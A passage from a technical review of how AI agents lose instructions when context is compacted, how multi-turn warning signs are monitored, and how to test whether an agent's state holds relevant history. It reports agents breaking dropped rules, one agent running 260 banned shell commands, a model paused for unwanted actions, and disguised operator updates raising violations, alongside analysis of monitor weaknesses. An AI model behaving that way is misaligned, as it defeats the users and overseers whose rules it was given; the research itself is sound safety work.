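Some of that loss occurred even without compaction. With the full history, including the instruction in the first message, the model chose the obedient response only 65.1% of the time, which gives 36% on the same scale. An instruction can lose much of its influence just by being far back in a long text.

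The effect of compaction was clearer when the model could write freely and call tools. On the six instructions suited to this test, the model followed the instruction 73% of the time with the full history, 32% with the summary, and 28% when it had never received the instruction.

### From a missing rule to a broken one

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents break a rule once it is no longer in their context. Each session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then did harmless work before receiving a request that it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. Chen checked whether the agent's tool call broke the rule, for instance by putting an outside address in the recipient field.

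Across seven models and nine rules, no agent broke a rule that was still in its full history. After one compaction, 30% did, with rates from 0% to 59% depending on the model. When Chen never gave agents the rule, 47% took the action it forbids.

Agents never broke a rule in the 90 sessions where the summary kept it, but they broke it in 38% of the 315 sessions where the summary dropped it. In some of these sessions, planted text had interfered with the summary, but a smaller recheck of compacted sessions by three judge models gave similar figures, 0% and 40%. Chen also edited summaries directly. The model GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and never broke it when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

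To separate the quality of the summary from the caution of the agent, Chen had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows how often the agent broke the rule, with 15 sessions for each pair:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

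GLM looked safe when it worked from its own summaries but broke the rule in about half the sessions when it worked from another model's. Chen concludes that the summariser drives the failures and the agent does not. The table supports the claim about summarisers better than the claim about agents. Average violation rates range from 9% to 60% across summarisers, but also from 29% to 55% across agents. When both worked from DeepSeek's summaries, Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek did.

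The effect also depended on the kind of rule. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for five organisational rules, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write emails in English, but by only 6 points for four norms that models usually follow without being told, such as not disclosing someone's social security number. Training builds these norms into the model, where compaction cannot remove them, while a company's spending limit exists only in the text. A developer who tests an agent only with obviously dangerous requests could therefore miss the problem.

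Chen's sessions make violations more likely than in ordinary use because the summaries were deliberately short and the last request always invited the agent to break the rule. When Chen cut the summary's word limit from 300 to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%.

In the real coding sessions Salle and colleagues examined, half of the dropped instructions never became relevant again. Among instructions that did, agents violated 7 of 24 dropped ones (29%) and 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Results from ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program under rules against cheating, were just as uncertain. Agents broke a rule after 0.6% of the summaries that dropped it and 0.3% of those that kept it. Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 runs, and in 10 of them it did so before any compaction,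 so a violation late in a long session doesn't necessarily mean the agent has forgotten the rule.

### Why one study finds 17% and another 81%

Wang and colleagues' average of 17% and the 81% that Salle and colleagues found in real coding sessions measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict.

The most obvious difference was in the instructions. More than a third of those in the coding sessions described what the agent should build, which summaries seldom lose. Wang and colleagues excluded such requirements and studied only rules about how to do a task. Summaries retained around 64% of the comparable instructions in the coding sessions, those about working methods or limits on scope. Comparing only these instructions narrows the gap by roughly a quarter.

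Differences between the models probably account for much of the rest. Wang and colleagues mostly tested small or open-weight models, plus one inexpensive OpenAI model, while the real sessions came from Claude Code users. The choice of model can matter a great deal. In Salle and colleagues' ProgramBench runs, Claude Opus 4.6 kept most of the rules in its summaries, while GPT-5.3-Codex lost nearly all of them with the same agent software and summary prompt.

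The conversations also differed from real sessions. To reach 100,000 tokens, Wang and colleagues joined an average of 128 separate chats on similar topics, or about seven tool-use sessions, into one conversation. A summariser could reasonably treat an instruction from the first chat as no longer relevant. In a real session, the user is usually still working on the same project and may have given the instruction recently.

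Wang and colleagues also tested 126 instructions that people had written in real bug reports and feature requests, each followed by one continuous coding session. No summariser kept more than 28.6% of them, so artificial instructions and stitched conversations can't be the whole explanation. No experiment has varied the model, the conversation and the type of instruction one at a time, so neither 17% nor 81% is a good estimate for any particular agent.

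### Keeping instructions out of the summary

The simplest remedy is to tell the summariser to preserve every lasting instruction. But on the chats, the hardest of the three settings, this raised retention only from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3-30B.

Software can instead store the rule separately and add it back, word for word, after every compaction, which Chen calls pinning. Pinning reduced violations to 0% in all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. It did not make agents overcautious. In a test, agents with a pinned rule completed 99% of permitted requests, such as a purchase under the spending limit, compared with 90% when the rule was in their full history.

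Pinning also works over many rounds. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a coding agent needed ten facts throughout a long session. When the software reinserted them, all ten were present after each of 138 compactions. Without reinsertion, none were present after 106 of 108 compactions. The agent that lacked the facts eventually ran 260 shell commands to search the software's log files for them, although every phase of the task had begun with a ban on such commands. An agent can therefore disobey an instruction that is both present and recent.

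To identify the rules that software should pin, Wang and colleagues used a small language model that checks each user message for instructions meant to last. The model adds any it finds to a list, which the software places after the summary. Retention rose to between 90% and 95% in the three settings, and the share of choices that followed the instructions rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The model took at most 13 seconds to read 100,000 tokens of conversation.

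These results may be better than a user could expect in practice. The small model looks for instructions that are meant to last, and in the standard version of the test, every instruction made this explicit by beginning with "For the rest of this session". People often don't say how long an instruction applies, and the model is instructed to discard doubtful cases. It also reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a company policy that the agent had opened as a file.

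A developer can avoid extraction by putting the rule in the system message, the text at the start of the context that sets out how the model should behave. Many agent programs do not compact this message. In Chen's tests with organisational rules, compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in the system message, but it raised them by 50 points when the rule came from the user, 45 when it came from the agent's saved memory, and 33 when it came from a tool's output. However, usually only whoever sets up the agent can edit the system message, so this does not help with an instruction a user gives halfway through a task.

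Some programs let users save lasting rules in a file, but whether those rules survive compaction can depend on the file's location. Claude Code reloads the main instruction file in a project's top folder after compaction. Rules that apply only to certain files enter the conversation when the agent opens one of those files, and Anthropic warns that compaction then summarises them away with the rest of the conversation.

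An agent with many rules may not have room for all of them in its context. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) proposes that software keep trusted rules in a separate register and check, before each decision, that the context contains every applicable rule in full. If the rules do not fit, the agent must stop instead of working from a shortened version. This prevents rules from being lost unnoticed, but an agent whose rules do not fit may refuse to do legitimate work.

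### Requiring approval in the tool

All of these remedies put the instruction back in the model's context, but the model may still disobey it. After the incident, OpenClaw told Yue that it had saved her approval requirement to its memory as a hard rule. Such a note is only more text for the model to read. Anthropic likewise describes Claude Code's memory files as context, not enforced settings.

An approval requirement built into a tool still works if the model forgets the rule. If the delete command had required Yue to press a button, the lost instruction would have led to an unexpected request and no deletions. Claude Code users can write rules that block a particular command or make the software ask before running it. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, both kinds of rule apply even in the mode that otherwise lets the agent act without asking. Compaction doesn't affect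 these rules because the software enforces them.

The weakness of this approach is that people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, so human checking is weakest in the long sessions where compaction is most likely. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful.

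An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and its success rate did not fall as sessions got longer. But the study tested commands that anyone would recognise as dangerous. Deleting old newsletters is harmless unless the user has said to wait, so an automated check could enforce Yue's rule only if it was also given the rule.

Requiring approval suits actions that software can recognise, such as deleting an email, spending money or changing a particular folder. It is much less useful for instructions about how to work, such as preferring primary sources, and summaries often lose those instructions.

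### Instructions that change

Protecting an instruction from deletion can also keep it in force for too long. Suppose a user tells an agent to delete nothing without approval, later allows it to delete newsletters freely, and then withdraws that permission. The small model that maintains Wang and colleagues' list adds new instructions and skips duplicates, but it never removes or replaces an entry. The agent could end up with two contradictory instructions and have to work out which one still applies.

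Outdated information influences agents. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) studies agents that inherit a stored rule after a newer record has replaced it and can check only a limited number of records before acting. Some follow the old rule, although the experiment does not show how often stored rules go out of date in practice. The effect can be subtle. In an example from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a user asks for resources on Indian classical music, and the agent recommends suitable ones but connects them to the user's earlier interest in the Pacific Islands.

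Software that allows changes to a pinned rule must verify who is making them. Chen found that a message disguised as a policy update from the operator raised violations of pinned rules from 0% to 17%. Adding a statement that nothing in the conversation could override the rule lowered the rate only to 10%. Chen argues that real updates should reach the software through a separate channel that text in the conversation cannot imitate. For a personal assistant, that might be a settings page where the user can see every active instruction and delete the ones that no longer apply.

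*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that software also keep a record of each compaction. The record would list which pinned instructions the summary kept or dropped and point to the full transcript. A similar record for long-term memory would show which entries the user had since replaced or withdrawn. With a compaction record, Yue could have checked whether compaction had removed her instruction.

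## Warning signs that appear only across many turns

A series of messages or actions can show growing danger even when each one looks acceptable alone, just as a patient's blood pressure can fall steadily before any single reading sets off an alarm. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks for help with coursework and, over a long conversation, also mentions poor sleep, reduced appetite and missed classes.

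An agent's actions can add up in the same way. In a case from *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), a patient asks an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant. The dashboard shows headaches and muscle twitching, and the agent then changes the stimulation level, pulse duration and frequency on its own initiative. Each change could look like a minor adjustment, but together they alter the treatment of someone who already has side effects.

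A danger that appears only across many turns goes unnoticed because the software checks one step at a time, or because the model does not connect the steps. In both cases, the full record may still be in the context window, unlike an instruction that compaction has dropped.

### Four scores and an alarm

Suppose a monitor gives each message a risk score between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm at 0.6. Four messages in a row score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. A rule that checks each message separately never raises an alarm.

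A slope rule could raise an alarm if the slope of the last four scores is at least 0.1 per message. It would do so at the fourth message. A running total goes 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.4, so it passes 0.6 at the third. But a total can only grow, and any conversation that goes on long enough will set it off. One remedy is to subtract an allowance, here 0.2, for each message and never let the total fall below zero:

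$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 0.2),$$

where $x_t$ is the latest score and the total starts at zero. It then goes 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and raises the alarm at the fourth message.

The table applies the four rules to this conversation and to four harmless ones, and shows which message sets off the alarm:

| Conversation | Scores | Each message alone | Slope | Running total | Total with allowance |
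|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepening distress | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | None | 4th | 3rd | 4th |
| Joke about a deadline | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 4th | 4th | 4th | None |
| Mild grumbling that soon passes | 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | None | 4th | 4th | None |
| Small talk | 0.1 every time | None | None | 6th | None |
| Steady low mood, already in treatment | 0.3 every time | None | None | 2nd | 6th |

The total with an allowance works well here, but it would miss a single explicit statement of intent that scored 0.7. So a monitor still needs the single-message rule for clear emergencies.

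Noise adds more false alarms. If each score has a random error of about 0.1, the slope over four messages has a typical error of 0.045, so a flat conversation will appear to rise by 0.1 or more per message about 1.3% of the time. A conversation of 100 messages contains 25 separate groups of four, which gives at least a 27% chance of a false alarm.

Adding up scores also fails when the danger comes from a combination of steps. An agent that reads a confidential file and then emails someone outside the company may have leaked the file, whereas an agent that sends the email first has not. The total score is the same in either order, so a monitor has to consider the steps together to tell the two cases apart.

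### Distress mentioned in passing

Peart and colleagues tested whether language models make such connections. With three mental health support workers, they wrote nine scenarios covering depression, psychosis and domestic abuse, each at three levels of severity. In every scenario, the user follows the same 21-message script of everyday requests, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg. Five remarks, such as "sorry slow, not sleeping well", appear either together in the last message or one at a time in every fifth message.

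Two of the support workers decided how strongly a model should respond in each case, from suggesting help to putting the user's safety before the task. The table shows how often six models' replies to the last message were at least that strong:

| Model | Remarks together | Remarks spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
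| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers hardly changed their expectations when the remarks were spread out, and only one expected a weaker response, in one scenario. The models had the same information in both versions, so the drop comes from how they used it.

The lowest figures partly reflect a demanding standard. GPT-5.5 at least suggested getting support in 71% of the spread-out conversations. The test also scored only the last reply, so a model that recommended a doctor five messages earlier but did not repeat the advice would fail. Responses stronger than expected still passed, so a model that treated every conversation as an emergency would have scored 100%.

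Peart and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Liu and colleagues that presented the same messages about suicide risk in three ways. Assistants intervened appropriately in 42% of cases when they received each message separately, 50% when the messages formed a five-turn conversation, and 88% when one prompt contained them all. That prompt also told the assistant to consider all the earlier statements, which may explain much of the difference.

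Models respond to accumulating warning signs when users state them openly. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), the odds that a model acknowledged the risk rose by 62% roughly every two turns as users disclosed more. The remarks in Peart and colleagues' script are harder to act on because each accompanies a request for something else.

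Detection can also get worse as a conversation goes on. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) scored how well older models detected a crisis at each of ten turns. In a conversation with a lonely retiree who was becoming dependent on the chatbot, GPT-4o's score fell from 10 at the first turn to 4 at the eighth, while GPT-5-mini's stayed at about 9.9.

### What OpenAI has said since August 2025

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work better in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent but give an unsafe answer many messages later.

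Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations that the company had chosen because they were especially likely to cause failures.

OpenAI made the larger change in May 2026. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation. It also introduces "safety summaries", short factual notes that a separate model writes to carry such signs into later conversations. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

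OpenAI reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of possible harm to others. Across separate conversations, the improvements with GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52%. The post gives no before-and-after rates, so these figures do not show how often the model still fails.

Peart and colleagues ran their tests in June and July 2026, after this announcement, and GPT-5.5 still did badly. But they used the API, which lacks ChatGPT's additional safeguards. OpenAI's work also focused on suicide, self-harm and violence, while most of the support workers' scenarios were less acute. The results are compatible with OpenAI's, but they suggest that progress on acute cases has not extended to less acute ones.

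### False alarms in long conversations

Some developers use a separate classifier to check each message in light of the conversation so far. Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026), in *MindGuard*, built one for mental health chatbots and tested it on 67 conversations in which psychologists played patients. Other psychologists marked only 3.7% of the 1,134 user messages as unsafe, but 25.4% of the conversations contained at least one. The table shows how many safe messages each classifier flagged when its threshold was set to catch 90% or 95% of the unsafe ones:

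| Classifier | False alarms at 90% detection | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| MindGuard 4B | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.6% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 8.4% | 13.3% |

Small error rates per message add up over a conversation. The conversations averaged 17 user messages. If errors were independent, a false alarm rate of 5.4% per message would produce at least one false alarm in about 61% of harmless conversations of that length. The real figure is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same conversations. Farinhas and colleagues warn that needless escalation can damage trust and make people less willing to open up, and that their classifier may miss gradual patterns, especially across several sessions.

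*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) adds a second model that checks each flagged message before the chatbot changes its response. In 662 simulated conversations, the system caught 92% of the risky ones and wrongly flagged 15% of the safe ones, and it did no worse in longer conversations. The psychologists who supplied the correct answers did not always agree on when the risk began. When they disagreed, they were about two turns apart on average, so no detector can match every psychologist's timing.

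About three quarters of those conversations were risky, but among the general public such cases are rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 150 in every 100,000, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A detector with Areias and colleagues' error rates would flag 138 of those 150 along with about 15,000 other users, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. Ordinary conversations should be easier to recognize as safe than the mental health conversations in the test, but even a 1% false alarm rate would produce about seven false alarms for every true one.

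A detector this imprecise can still be useful if an alarm only prompts a gentle question, but it would be a poor basis for calling the police.

### Judging an agent's steps together

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) compared monitors for agents whose harmless-looking steps can add up to a data leak. They collected 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and computing tasks. Their monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its latest action can be undone. It uses earlier runs of the same type of task to estimate how likely a violation is within the next few steps.

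They tested the monitors on 72 runs, 38 of which ended in a violation:

| Monitor | Violations caught | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language model, each step alone | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language model, with the last three steps | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Running state and type of task | 94.7% | 11.8% |

The type of task could account for almost all of the result in the last row, which makes it weaker evidence for tracking the whole run than it appears. All of the communication runs and 80% of the data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 3% to 4% of the system administration and debugging runs. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, regardless of what the agent did, would have caught 97% of violations and wrongly flagged 12% of the safe runs.

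The monitor had another advantage because the same rules defined both its running state and what counted as a violation. The language model that judged the steps was Claude Haiku, a small model, and it was never given a whole run. When it was given three steps instead of one, it caught two more violations but also wrongly flagged three more safe runs, and both differences could be due to chance.

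*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives language models the whole history. It uses 1,139 simulated runs, each with a first sign of danger and a later point at which the harm becomes irreversible. After every step, a model must decide whether to stop the agent. The model succeeds if it stops the run between those two points and identifies the type of risk.

GPT-4o did best, at 41%, though it had also produced the first version of the labels. The 16 models, mostly from 2025 or earlier, averaged 28%. They overreacted even with access to the history, stopping 47% of runs before any sign of danger had appeared and fewer than 1% too late.

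Some premature stops were reactions to individual words. When Sun and colleagues replaced words such as "knife" and "transfer" with neutral ones, 115 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's premature stops moved into the correct period. Every run in the test eventually became dangerous, so the results don't show how often the models would interrupt a run that stayed harmless.

Developers have started to monitor whole runs. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that it paused internal use of a long-running model after the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI concluded that checking individual actions was no longer enough. Its new monitor reviews the entire run and can pause it and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false.

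When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. The company has since adjusted the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions, but the post gives no false alarm rate.

### Reasons not to keep everything

A system that remembers every sign of distress also remembers much that people may not want brought up again. *HUSH-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 2,400 harmless requests, each with a history that contained a sensitive disclosure. In one case, a user asked for a quiet Saturday plan to "feel like myself again". A good answer would draw on the user's interest in painting and cycling, while bringing up their gender transition and LGBTQ support group would be intrusive.

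Xu and colleagues scored how much models used the history without being asked, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without memory, all four models scored close to 0. With memory, GPT-5.4-mini scored between 9 and 27, depending on the memory system, and the other three scored between 51 and 83. The three systems that retrieved only selected memories gave the model the marked disclosure in fewer than a third of cases, but most models still scored high because related entries and summaries remained. Deleting one sensitive entry may therefore not be enough to protect someone's privacy.

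Refusing to answer may not protect a sensitive attribute either. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), simulated users refused to discuss a personal attribute more often when the truth was sensitive, and a refusal shifted the agent's next guess towards the sensitive answers. The study also tracks wrong guesses that an agent carries from one session to the next. A mistaken note that someone was once suicidal could affect many later conversations.

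An early remark can also affect how a model responds to later, harmless ones. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' responses to messages of the same emotional depth after different conversation histories. The responses differed, particularly in whether the model accepted or challenged the user's view of the situation. The difference depended on how much vulnerable material the user had shared in total, not on its order or its most intense moment. Most of the differences shrank but were still detectable after four turns of shallow conversation. Some carry-over is reasonable, since a friend would also stay careful for a while after a painful confession.

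Chatbot evaluations can miss these warning signs too. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) deliberately withheld the conversation history from the model that rated each reply, so that a bad early reply would not lower the ratings of later ones. The rater still received a summary of the context, which described the user's situation and the expected outcome. This approach suits a test of individual replies, but it can't detect a danger that only the sequence reveals.

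Monitoring also takes time and money. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's test, the language model took about 0.6 seconds to judge each step, which adds about three minutes to a 300-step run. Looking up a small running state took less than a hundredth of a millisecond. A monitor that rereads the whole run at every step processes roughly as much text as the agent itself.

A short record that expires, such as OpenAI's safety summaries, takes fewer resources and exposes less private information, but it can still be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI's summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A short expiry period protects someone who has recovered, but it could also erase the first signs of a decline that takes months.

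## Testing whether an agent uses the trajectory

An agent can fail to use the past because its state has lost the information, or because it ignores or misreads information the state still holds. Researchers can test for lost information using recorded data alone. To test whether the agent uses the information correctly, they have to change the history and see whether its decision changes as it should.

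### Checking a state for missing history

In *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020) developed a statistical test of the Markov property. Suppose the state is the current mean arterial pressure. Half of the patients at 65 mmHg were at 85 an hour ago and will be at 60 in an hour. The others were at 50 and will be at 70. Someone who knows only the current reading would do best to predict 65 for the next one and 67.5 for the previous one. Both predictions are wrong for every patient, and the errors go together:

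| Patient | Error for the next reading | Error for the previous reading | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | −5 | +17.5 | −87.5 |
| Recovering | +5 | −17.5 | −87.5 |

If the current reading contained all the relevant information, the two errors would be unrelated and their product would average zero. The average here is −87.5, so the past contains relevant information that the current reading lacks.

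This simple product misses some kinds of dependence. If the next readings varied widely around 65 in falling patients and stayed close to 65 in recovering ones, the product would average zero even though the past still helped to predict the future. Shi and colleagues therefore apply the same idea to waves of many frequencies instead of the readings themselves. If $x_t = (z_t, a_t)$ is the state and action at time $t$, their test uses the fact that under the Markov property

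$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(e^{i\mu^{\top} z_{t+1}} - \varphi(\mu \mid x_t)\bigr)\bigl(e^{i\nu^{\top} x_{t-1}} - \psi(\nu \mid x_t)\bigr)\Bigr] = 0$$

for all frequencies $\mu$ and $\nu$. Here $i$ is the imaginary unit, $\varphi$ predicts the wave for the next state, and $\psi$ predicts the wave for the previous state and action. The test tries 100 random pairs of frequencies, repeats the comparison for moments further apart, and checks whether the largest departure from zero is too big to be due to chance.

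Machine-learning models make both predictions. The average is zero if either prediction is accurate, so one inaccurate model need not cause a false alarm.

Researchers can also use the test to choose how much history to keep. They start with a state that covers one time step and add earlier steps until the test no longer rejects the Markov property. Shi and colleagues did this with eight weeks of data from six people with type 1 diabetes. Each hour's record included blood glucose, carbohydrates eaten, exercise and insulin. They also trained an insulin policy on each state and estimated its value from the records of people whose data they had not used for training. Values closer to zero are better:

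| Hours in the state | p-value | Estimated value of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | −90.8 |
| 2 | 0.000 | −57.5 |
| 3 | 0.001 | −63.8 |
| 4 | 0.068 | −52.6 |
| 5 to 10 | (not needed) | −54.9 to −65.1 |

With a significance threshold of 0.01, the procedure stopped at four hours, and the four-hour policy also had the best estimated value. Most of the gain came from the second hour, and because there were only six people, the differences after that could be due to chance. The choice also depends on the threshold, since the four-hour state would have failed the test at 0.1.

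A state that passes the test may still lack history, because there may have been too little data to detect the problem. Shi and colleagues tried the test on a simulated game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and the agent hears it behind the correct door 70% of the time. No fixed number of past sounds is a complete state in this game. At a threshold of 0.1, the test detected this in well over half of the simulated datasets in almost every setting, but it missed some. The test also cannot detect an influence that nobody recorded, such as a drug reaction missing from the notes.

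The backward prediction is valid only if whoever chose the recorded actions relied on the current state alone. Doctors often base treatment on a patient's history too, so for hospital records, the test may depend entirely on the accuracy of the forward prediction.

The result is also only a yes or a no. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) proposes a score from 0 to 1 instead. One model predicts the next observation from the current observation and action, and the score is the share of its remaining error that can be removed by adding two earlier steps. Mysore tested the score by adding noise that carried over from one step to the next. More carry-over made the past more informative, so the score should have risen. It rose in 7 of 16 combinations of task and learning algorithm, mostly involving simulated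 walking and running robots. It fell in 8 because the first model had already accounted for the effect of the noise in simple tasks, so a low score is weak evidence that a state is sufficient.

### The lambda discrepancy

Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, look for missing history in the agent's estimates of future reward. The one-step version of temporal-difference learning, described earlier, treats the next observation as a complete state. Averaging the total rewards that actually followed does not. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 blends the two methods:

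$$G_t^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\lambda^{n-1} G_{t:t+n},$$

where $G_{t:t+n}$ is the reward over the next $n$ steps plus the estimated value of what the agent observes then. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the one-step estimate, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the actual totals. The **lambda discrepancy** is the typical difference between the estimates for two values of $\lambda$:

$$\Lambda = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\bigl(Q^{\lambda_1}(o,a) - Q^{\lambda_2}(o,a)\bigr)^2\bigr]}.$$

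$Q^{\lambda}(o,a)$ is the estimated value of taking action $a$ after observation $o$. The average covers the observations and actions that occur under the agent's policy. If the observations have the Markov property, the estimates agree, so the discrepancy is zero.

In the earlier ward example, the drug gives falling patients a 0.90 chance of a good outcome and recovering patients a 0.80 chance. Suppose the groups are the same size, every patient gets the drug, and the agent sees one reading an hour before the decision and one at the decision:

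| Observation | One-step estimate | Average of actual outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 85, an hour earlier | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 50, an hour earlier | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 65, at the decision | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The one-step estimates for 85 and 50 are equal because both readings lead to 65. They differ from the actual outcomes by 0.05 for half of the observations and match the other half, so the root-mean-square discrepancy is about 0.035.

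The discrepancy can vanish by coincidence. If the doctor gave the drug at random to seven patients in nine, falling and recovering patients would both have a 0.833 chance, and the two kinds of estimate would be equal. Allen and colleagues prove that if at least one policy that uses only the current observation produces a discrepancy, almost all such policies do, so a small random change to the policy should expose it.

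In a few problems, no policy reveals a discrepancy. Allen and colleagues describe a task in which the agent sees two colours in turn and must go up if they belong to the same family and down if they don't. The agent needs to remember the first colour to do well, but neither colour alone predicts the reward, so every estimate is zero. When they gave the agent a single bit of memory with random rules for updating it, a discrepancy almost always appeared.

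The theory also assumes that the value estimates have converged. With too little training, they may differ for reasons unrelated to history. Even so, when Allen and colleagues gave a recurrent network two value estimates and penalised the difference between them during training, its results improved in all four large test problems. In one, the agent could collect samples from rocks or leave immediately for a small reward. The ordinary networks learned to leave immediately and never improved, while the network with the penalty learned to do better.

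The lambda discrepancy, unlike the test by Shi and colleagues, ignores history that doesn't affect reward. But neither method shows that the history would change the best decision, so a state can fail either one and still be good enough to act on. Both also need many recorded sequences in a form that supports numerical prediction, which is hard to arrange for a language-model agent whose state is a page of text.

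### A matched pair test

A matched pair is two test cases with the same present but different histories. The two patients at 65 make a natural pair for testing whether an agent's decisions respond to the trajectory. Their current details must be identical, including the other vital signs, the treatment now running and the wording of the question. One record shows pressures of 85, 78, 71 and 65 over the past hour, and the other shows 50, 55, 60 and 65. Doctors should agree on the right action for each patient before anyone runs the test. Here, the falling patient should get the drug and the recovering one should not.

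The test also needs pairs whose histories differ in a way that should not matter. For example, both patients might be falling, but only one changed beds that morning. Other pairs should do the same with two recovering patients. The table shows how often five simple agents would get both decisions in a pair right:

| Agent's rule | One falling, one recovering | Both falling | Both recovering |
|---|---|---|---|
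| Always give the drug | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Never give the drug | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Toss a coin for each patient | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Give the drug if the patient changed beds | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Give the drug if the pressure is falling | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the test scored each decision separately, the first four agents would all average 50%. Scoring whole pairs separates them from the agent that uses the trend, but only if the test includes all three kinds of pair. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026), a study of when language models should act and when they should first ask for missing information, left out 134 pairs in which holding back was right both times. A model that never acted would have scored 100% on those pairs.

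Further pairs can vary the size of the fall or put the decisive readings earlier in a long record. In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) edited one vital sign at a time in intensive care admission notes and checked how often a model's prediction flipped, whether its estimated risk moved in the right direction, and whether larger changes had larger effects. Their edits changed current values, so they did not test the use of history, but the same measures would work for trends.

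Matched pairs for language-model agents can also differ in a single past event. *AstroMemBench* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) tests agents on simulated spacecraft tasks after 30 turns of history. In one task, the agent has to stow a supply line. It must disconnect the line first if the history records that the line was connected, but can stow it immediately if the history contains only a plan to connect it.

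### Why deleting the history shows less

A common shortcut is to delete the history and check whether accuracy falls. A fall shows that something in the history affected the agent, but not that the agent used it correctly. A car that copies its previous action would predict recorded driving less accurately without its history, even though relying on that history makes it drive badly. Accuracy can also fall because deletion removes the goal or gives the agent an input unlike anything in its training. If accuracy stays the same, the test may contain too few cases where the past matters.

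The benchmark in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) uses both deletion and matched pairs. One set of tests removes the agent's history. Another edits only the latest observation, and the edit should change the agent's action in some cases but not in others.

Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, tested Mem-0, a robot policy with a memory of past observations. In one simulated task, the robot picks up a block and must later return it to its original tray. The researchers built pairs of histories that started from different trays but ended with identical camera images, joint positions and instruction. They used the same random numbers for both histories in a pair, so only the memory could cause a difference.

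| Result | Returning a block | Swapping two blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Full task completed in ordinary runs | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Pairs in which the movement changed | 64 of 64 | 24 of 24 |
| Choices that were correct | 73% | 50% |
| Pairs correct in both directions on every repeat | 20 of 64 | 0 of 24 |

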